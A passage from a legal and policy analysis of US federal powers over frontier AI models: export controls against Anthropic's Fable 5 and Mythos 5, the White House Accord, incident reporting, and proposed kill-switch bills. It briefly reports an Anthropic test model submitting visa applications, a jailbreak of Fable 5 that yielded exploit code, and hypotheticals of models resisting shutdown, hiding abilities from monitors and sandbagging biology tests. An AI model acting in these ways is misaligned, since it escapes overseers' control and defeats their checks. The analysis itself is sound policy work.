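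OpenAI had the legal right to decide on Astra's release. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, much like the order's trusted-partner scheme, but the public can't tell whether officials asked for that. The first release came 27 days after the company's first warning, so a review that began with the warning would have fitted within the 30-day maximum. Astra is the easiest kind of case for the framework, because the danger was in cybersecurity and the developer wanted to cooperate. The framework would face a harder test if a company found a dangerous biological capability while a rival was about to launch.

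### Voluntary disclosure of weaknesses in encryption

Companies have also told the government about dangerous discoveries when nobody had been harmed. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to stronger encryption faster.

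Anthropic had published research on another type of encryption a few days earlier, after sharing it with the government and outside cryptographers. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but would not name the companies behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

This is the best evidence that voluntary reporting can work before any harm, but it is weaker evidence about biology. A company that reports a flaw in encryption helps the government repair it and can go on selling its model. People's vulnerability to a disease has no comparable repair, so the most obvious response to the example finding would be to restrict the model itself. The developer would therefore have much more to lose by reporting the finding.

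### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms partly as "police yourselves".

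The companies have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. They aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls the White House describes are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They would not detect the example finding, which concerns a model that obediently helps a person, although an auditor might notice it.

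On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its leaders soon warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. None of the applications went further, and the department's systems were not compromised.

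The task force called reporting and fixing such incidents a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. But the statement, as reported, named no penalty and no way to check compliance, and it cannot create a legal reporting duty without a statute behind it. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A large developer would still be unwise to ignore the warning, since the government had shown in June that it could take models offline.

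Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and "other issues". The example finding is not a breach, hack or jailbreak, so whether the system covers it will depend on how Michael defines "other issues". If he limits the system to events that have already happened, it will leave the same gap as California's and the EU's incident rules.

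The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, with biosecurity as one of its subjects, so it may yet deal with findings like the example. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The federal government does not appear to have issued the reporting system by early December. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, but it does not ask developers to report anything new. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations and lawsuits, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on legislation.

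### The example finding at federal level

In version A, the company does not have to tell any federal agency about the trial result. If it has an agreement with CAISI, government testers may examine the model before release and could discover the uplift, though a full trial with novices would take them months. If it joins the White House framework, the NSA will decide whether the model is covered based on its cyber capabilities. The company can keep the trial data to itself throughout and then release the model. The 2023 order would have required it to report the result, but the proposed quarterly rule might have let it wait up to three months.

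In version B, the access period before release has passed, so the White House framework is of little use. CAISI could test the model again if its agreement with the company covers released models, as the first two agreements did. The company has no deadline for notifying officials, but the task force's warning about delayed notification gives it a practical reason to call them early. However, that warning concerned incidents, and the company could argue that a laboratory result is not an incident.

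In version C, an independent evaluator has no duty to report and no formal place in the White House framework, which is for developers. If its contracts allow, the evaluator could take the result to CAISI, whose staff have the expertise to judge it. If CAISI is the evaluator, the government knows of the finding at once, perhaps before the developer's management does. CAISI still could not order the developer to do anything, so officials who wanted the model restricted would have to persuade the developer or find another agency with the legal power to act.

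## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad, to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone. There was no public evidence that anyone had been harmed. The order shows how fast the US government can act on a finding alone, but its legal basis was doubtful, and Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, before any court had ruled.

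### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which has strong hacking abilities. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the company had worked with the US government to test Fable 5 before the release and had received the government's approval.

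Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials in a call that ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* dates to Thursday 11 June.

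At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had less than 90 minutes to comply.

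The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide and kept its other models running. The shutdown seems to have taken longer than 90 minutes. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a log from a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. Willison lost access at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

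Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 did not change, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

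### What was known of harm

No official publicly identified a victim, an attack or a specific threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that nobody had shown the company a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result. A single-source report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) notes that Anthropic said the government had never raised this. Even if true, the report does not describe any damage done with the model.

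The government therefore acted before any known harm, but it acted on new information that someone could get past a safeguard, not on a finding about capability alone. Anthropic had already warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos models and had put safeguards on Fable 5 for that reason. In the example finding, no safeguard has failed, and the new information is how much the model helps a novice.

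### The dispute over how dangerous the bypass was

The government says Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Atlantic Council cites an anonymous White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

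Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence before the order.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend, but independent experts made a similar argument. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that many of them used other models for the same kind of work every day, and that they objected to the order because it took a useful tool away from American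 defenders. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which measures what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, from a capability-based approach, which treats a dangerous ability as enough even if other models have it too. Anthropic took the incremental-risk approach and compared Fable 5 with other models on sale in 2026, though its own policy uses an older, stricter baseline for novel biological weapons.

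Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous could mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so this approach could justify restricting almost any model.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass unlocked. It is less clear that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June, because they could not know whether someone would soon find a broader bypass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That argument does not depend on Amazon's report and would have applied equally on 9 June, when the government had reportedly approved the release.

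The government's dispute with Anthropic makes its motive for the June order harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some critics saw the order as another punishment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). That evaluation does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot test his claim.

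### How an "is informed" letter works

Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item, is faster because it takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Kessler, the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to approve such a letter, although they review licence applications.

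Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop US companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreign person in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

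Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22** lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil has legally exported it to the country the foreigner comes from. For example, a laboratory in California may need a licence to show controlled designs to a visiting French engineer. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally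 left deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 customer types a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

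The government could answer that customers can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. A rival can do this through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one.

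Customers abroad raise a similar problem, because Commerce must show that their remote use of a model counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions are still on its website and companies rely on them widely, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An agency can change its position, but it would normally have to explain why, and the letter to Anthropic contained no explanation.

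Congress has also acted as if existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreign remote access to technology that falls under the export rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that lawmakers think Commerce needs more authority. The bill is only modest evidence of a gap in existing law, since legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt about what the law already covers. The Act would also not decide whether a particular model is a controlled item.

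Harvard Law Review finds another possible defence in an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic had been selling access to Fable 5 to the public for three days. Commerce could respond that customers had received only answers, not the software. But that would weaken its main argument, because Anthropic could not have released the model to customers who never received it. The exception would help much less with Mythos 5, which only a few partners could use.

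The order was based on section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence services in listed countries, but it applied equally to a nurse in Canada. The order also did not identify which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as unprecedented.

On the other ground, the statute provides for controls on emerging technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process before acting against Anthropic. Kessler's later statement that "is informed" letters need no interagency review concerned the review of licence applications, not the identification of emerging technologies.

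The strength of the order therefore depended on whom it affected.

| People who lost access | What Commerce would have to show | How strong its case was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff who work with the weights | That the weights are controlled technology | Fairly strong, because these employees handle the technology itself |
| Foreign customers inside the United States | That answering a prompt releases technology | Weak, given the 2016 rule |
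| Customers abroad | That remote use is an export | Weak, given the three opinions |
| US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | Nothing, because the letter did not cover them | They lost access because Anthropic could not identify them |

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, went further, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic may therefore have shut down more than the law required. But testing that theory would have risked criminal penalties, and the company was also preparing to go public.

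### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, considers the legal framework at least plausible. He suggests that Commerce could treat a model's answers, as well as the model itself, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a cyber-weapon might qualify. The company plainly releases each answer to the user, so this theory avoids the argument about release. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to make.

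There is also a case for the order's worldwide scope. An order limited to Chinese and Russian nationals would have been easy to evade, because a foreign intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record on the models' hacking abilities gives the government some factual basis for fearing diversion. If the company's filters were unreliable, a temporary ban on all foreign access could have been a reasonable precaution.

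The statute helps the government too. It lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control, which suggests Congress expected Commerce to act quickly against individual companies. It also exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. A challenger would therefore have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

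These arguments would probably have been enough to defend a narrower letter, such as one covering the model's weights or customers with suspected links to listed intelligence services. They don't solve the main problem with the letter Lutnick sent, which is that Commerce had said for years in its published guidance that this kind of access was not an export.

### How the order ended, and what it left unsettled

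According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic agreed, in return for the order being lifted, to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter did not set criteria for doing so or promise a hearing or an appeal.

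Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notify them of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns. The example finding is neither a jailbreak nor misuse, so Anthropic could withhold a similar result without breaking its promise to notify officials. They might still discover the uplift through early access.

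The main lawsuit ended without a ruling, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no judgment to rely on. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral, but its account of the dismissal is probably reliable.

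Congress asked questions but did not intervene. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use. Kessler addressed some of these questions in testimony in July but did not publish a standard for future cases.

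Officials have since presented the order as a warning to other companies. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in Trump's June executive order. In October, Emil Michael of the Super Intelligence Force called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He recalled that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

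Such threats can work even if the legal theory behind them is weak. A developer that loses its main product for 18 days suffers most of the damage before a court can rule, so it may agree to a request it could lawfully refuse.

### Whether export controls fit a biological finding better

For the example finding, Commerce could use 15 C.F.R. 744.4 instead of a rule about military intelligence. Under that section, a company needs a licence to export an item that it knows someone will use to develop, produce or use chemical or biological weapons. Commerce can also require a licence by sending an "is informed" letter when it sees an unacceptable risk of such use. The example developer knows that its model helps novices, but not that any particular customer wants a weapon, so it would probably need a licence only after receiving a letter.

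This rule would suit the finding better than section 744.22 suited Fable 5. It covers biological weapons anywhere in the world, so a worldwide order would not conflict with a list of countries. The evidence would also be more relevant, because a controlled trial in which novices succeed three times as often bears directly on the barrier to a biological weapon, whereas Amazon's report contained little about foreign intelligence services.

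But section 744.4 still applies only if there is an export, and if answering a prompt about hacking is not an export, then answering one about biology is not an export either.

Commerce might avoid this problem with 15 C.F.R. 744.6, which controls what US persons do as well as what they export. It requires a licence for supporting work on biological weapons, and support can include performing a service. Commerce can also warn a company by letter that an activity carries this risk. Running a chatbot is much more like performing a service than releasing technology. But Commerce usually has a suspect buyer or weapons programme in mind. With the example model, it could not say which customer was dangerous, so it would have to argue that serving the general public creates an unacceptable risk of supporting a weapon.

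Rozenshtein's theory about answers is also stronger in biology, because the export rules already control some technology for producing dangerous pathogens. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) says that a model's outputs sometimes count as controlled technology. But the rules exempt published information. If the model tripled novices' success by explaining published methods well and catching their mistakes, its answers might contain nothing the rules control.

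The example developer could also use Anthropic's defence. The developer's trial compared its model with the internet but not with rival models. If those models help novices just as much, an order against one company would do little to stop an attacker, though Commerce could send letters to the other companies too.

None of these rules gives Commerce a general power to stop US citizens from using a model in the United States. Giving technology to an American there is not an export, and the deemed-export rule covers only foreign persons. Section 744.6 does not depend on the customer's nationality in the same way, but it controls support for weapons work, not ordinary use of a product. Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A company that checked passports could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans, which would leave the model available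 to an American who wanted to build a biological weapon.

### The example finding under export controls

In version A, Commerce can send a letter before the launch if officials hear of the result. This would delay sales in Europe and Britain, and probably in the United States too if the company could not verify its users' nationality. The letter's legal basis would be firmest for the company's own foreign researchers, who would need licences to work with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude the people needed to fix the problem. Homeland Security News Wire points out that a biological evaluation could itself release controlled information to whoever runs it, so the company may have needed a licence for its foreign staff to run the trial, even before it had a result.

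In version B, Commerce could send its letter the day it learned of the finding, without a hearing or prior evaluation. The company would probably take the model offline everywhere, as Anthropic did, while the European Commission was still asking for the trial data. If the company challenged the order, it would have good arguments about remote access but might wait months for a judgment. If it had already published the weights, the exception for published software would probably defeat the order.

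Version C most resembles the events of June, because Amazon, not Anthropic, found the bypass. If an independent evaluator took the example result to Commerce and officials found it credible, an order could follow within days. A small laboratory might struggle to get the attention that Amazon's chief executive reportedly received. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if disclosures can lead to a shutdown.

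## Other federal powers, and bills that would create a new one

If officials doubted that export controls would survive in court, they might try to stop the example model under four older federal laws. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government restrain information because of its content, but only nuclear information. The laws on biological weapons and dangerous pathogens cover what people do and what materials they hold. The President's emergency economic powers have an exception for information. Members of Congress have proposed new powers to suspend a model, and one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, might allow this on a capability finding alone. Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

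### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the Act makes it secret from the moment anyone creates it. Under ordinary classification, information becomes secret only if an official decides it should be, and only if the government owns, produced or controls it. Under the Act, a student who worked out a bomb design from library books would have created Restricted Data.

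The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction before publication, against anyone who "is about to" break the Act.

The government used this power in 1979 in *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Zhang and Henderson's analysis for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he collected the material from public sources and from interviews with scientists and government employees. The government conceded that the science was publicly available, but argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together before.

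Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren held that his case was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction in that case, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one in his. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had ruled on his decision. The only precedent is therefore a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which doesn't bind other courts.

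Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's answer could be Restricted Data too, even if the model derived it from public sources. If the model is closed, perhaps only its answers would be secret, and the developer could filter them. If the developer releases the weights, it can no longer control the filter, so the weights might also count as secret. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer to find out what its model reveals.

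Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a developer would be liable. That is probably too confident for a criminal case, because Morland chose to publish a particular article, while a company selling a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance what it will tell each customer. An injunction would be easier to get, because once officials had shown the company a dangerous answer, it could hardly deny having reason to believe that the next one might do harm. Zhang and Henderson also think Warren inferred the publisher's state of mind largely from how dangerous the information was. On that approach, a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could be used as evidence against it, which would give it a reason to publish fewer.

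If the example trial had concerned bomb design, officials could have gone to court before the launch, relying on the content of the model's answers rather than the threefold gain. A model that taught novices only unclassified workshop skills might help them just as much without revealing any Restricted Data.

### The biological weapons offence and its injunction

The main federal offence, 18 U.S.C. 175, applies to anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". It also covers knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The example developer has no pathogen and doesn't know of any customer who wants a weapon. Knowing that some unidentified customer might misuse its product does not amount to knowingly helping that customer, so the developer has not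 committed this offence.

A companion section, 18 U.S.C. 177, lets the government seek a civil injunction against the same conduct. It also covers "preparation, solicitation, attempt, threat, or conspiracy", so officials don't have to wait until someone has made a weapon. They could use it against a customer who was planning an attack with the model's help, and perhaps against a company that knowingly kept serving that customer. But the preparation must be for conduct that section 175 prohibits, which does not include launching a chatbot, even one that is very capable in biology.

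Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), comes closer to regulating knowledge. It prohibits teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, or distributing information about how to make them, but only if the person intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends this. A company that sells a general-purpose model with a warning and a filter has no such intention or knowledge, though the statute might apply to someone who released a model to help terrorists.

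### Why pathogens are controlled and biological knowledge is not

The select agent rules are the main federal controls on dangerous biological materials. A laboratory must register before it can "possess, use, or transfer" any pathogen or toxin on a government list. The FBI screens the people who will have access, and officials can inspect the laboratory and suspend its registration. The rules also cover some genetic material, such as DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

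They do not cover written instructions for making that virus. If the novices in the example trial had handled a listed pathogen, officials could have shut down the laboratory, but the model would have stayed on sale. A developer can avoid even the shutdown by running the trial with harmless organisms that require the same skills.

Congress could write a born-secret rule for biology, but the reasons for the nuclear rule don't apply as well there. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the US government held most of the world's knowledge of bomb design, and that knowledge had few civilian uses. Universities, hospitals and companies in many countries developed biological knowledge, and a method for growing a dangerous virus may also be a step in making a vaccine. A rule covering "all data concerning" the manufacture of biological weapons would include much of microbiology,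 a lot of it already published.

In December 2011, a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The board had no power to stop publication. It changed its advice in March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, and both appeared later that year. Under a biological version of the Atomic Energy Act, the government could have asked a court to block publication.

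A narrower secrecy rule, limited to a few methods for making pathogens more dangerous, would do less damage to research. But it might not cover the example finding if the model had helped mainly with ordinary techniques.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order can take effect the same day, without a hearing.

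The first difficulty is that the threat must have a foreign source, and the example model was made in the United States. Officials would have to describe the threat as foreign attackers who might use the model. That could support a ban on serving customers in certain countries, but hardly a ban on selling the model to Americans. As with export controls, the company might still switch the model off for everyone if it couldn't tell which customers the ban covered.

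The Act also bars the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, which carries its users' videos across borders. An AI company would argue that its model's answers are also information.

The government can reply that, under Treasury's sanctions regulations, the exemption protects only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot composes its answer only after the customer asks. It can also point out that the exemption leaves out some exports that other laws control to prevent the spread of weapons. It would then have to show that those controls cover the model's answers, which was already a weak point in the order against Anthropic.

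The Defense Production Act would not fill the gap either, since at most it might help officials obtain the trial data.

### The First Amendment objection

A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The example finding falls well short of that standard because it contains no sign of a coming attack.

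The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that developing and using AI involves many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects. It fears that a president could use a broad power over dangerous models to punish a company for being "too woke" or for spreading supposed misinformation. Customers could also object, because the Constitution protects people's right to receive information.

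The reply is that the government would be regulating what a product does, not what anyone believes. Courts have accepted that software can be speech and still allowed the government to restrict what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, although millions of Americans used it to express themselves. In cases like these the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a deliberate epidemic would clearly count as an important interest.

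This reply works better for hacking than for biology. The DVD program worked whether or not its user understood it, and a model that breaks into a computer also acts on the world. A biology answer has an effect only if a person reads it and acts on it, so it is more like Morland's article. Some judges may not regard such an answer as speech at all. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech in May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide.

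Courts distrust orders that single out a subject, such as an order to block certain biology answers. Withdrawing the whole model avoids this problem but also removes millions of harmless conversations. A short order limited to the dangerous answers, with written reasons and quick access to a judge, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge. A ban like the one in June, with no published evidence, would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

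### Four proposals for a power to stop a model

The two House bills have published texts. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) the same month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the FRONTIER Act developed from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of a Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI rules for three years.

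Most of what is known about the Senate proposal comes from unnamed aides and a lobbyist quoted in CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must be shown | Is a capability finding enough? | How long an order lasts | How a company can challenge it |
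|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a "covered incident" has occurred | No | No limit stated | Petition within 48 hours, or the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Possibly | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Departmental hearing, then the federal district court in Washington |
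| Senate proposal, September 2026 | The federal government; details under negotiation | That a model is unsafe | Possibly | Not reported | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage | Probably not | Not reported | The court decides before the model stops |

### Why the Kill Switch Act would not cover the example

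Lieu has cited the June order as a reason for his bill. According to Mandiner, a Hungarian news site, he said Commerce had awkwardly resorted to an export law to keep Anthropic's models from the public. But his bill would not have authorised that order either, because officials' only evidence was a demonstration by Amazon's researchers.

A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It can take four forms:

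- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- people lose control of a model.

Three of these require no harm, so the bill allows the government to act early. But it is designed for models that misbehave, whereas the example model does what its user asks. Its exclusion for testing is also wider than California's. If engineers discovered that the model had deliberately done badly on its biology tests, the company would probably have to report this under SB 53. It would not be a covered incident under Lieu's bill, because the deception happened in a structured test.

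The bill tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to maintain ways of slowing or disabling a model when there is a "credible risk" of a future incident. But the Secretary could not order a company to use them until an incident had occurred.

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the Hugging Face attack that led Lieu and Moran to introduce it began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill may therefore not cover that kind of event.

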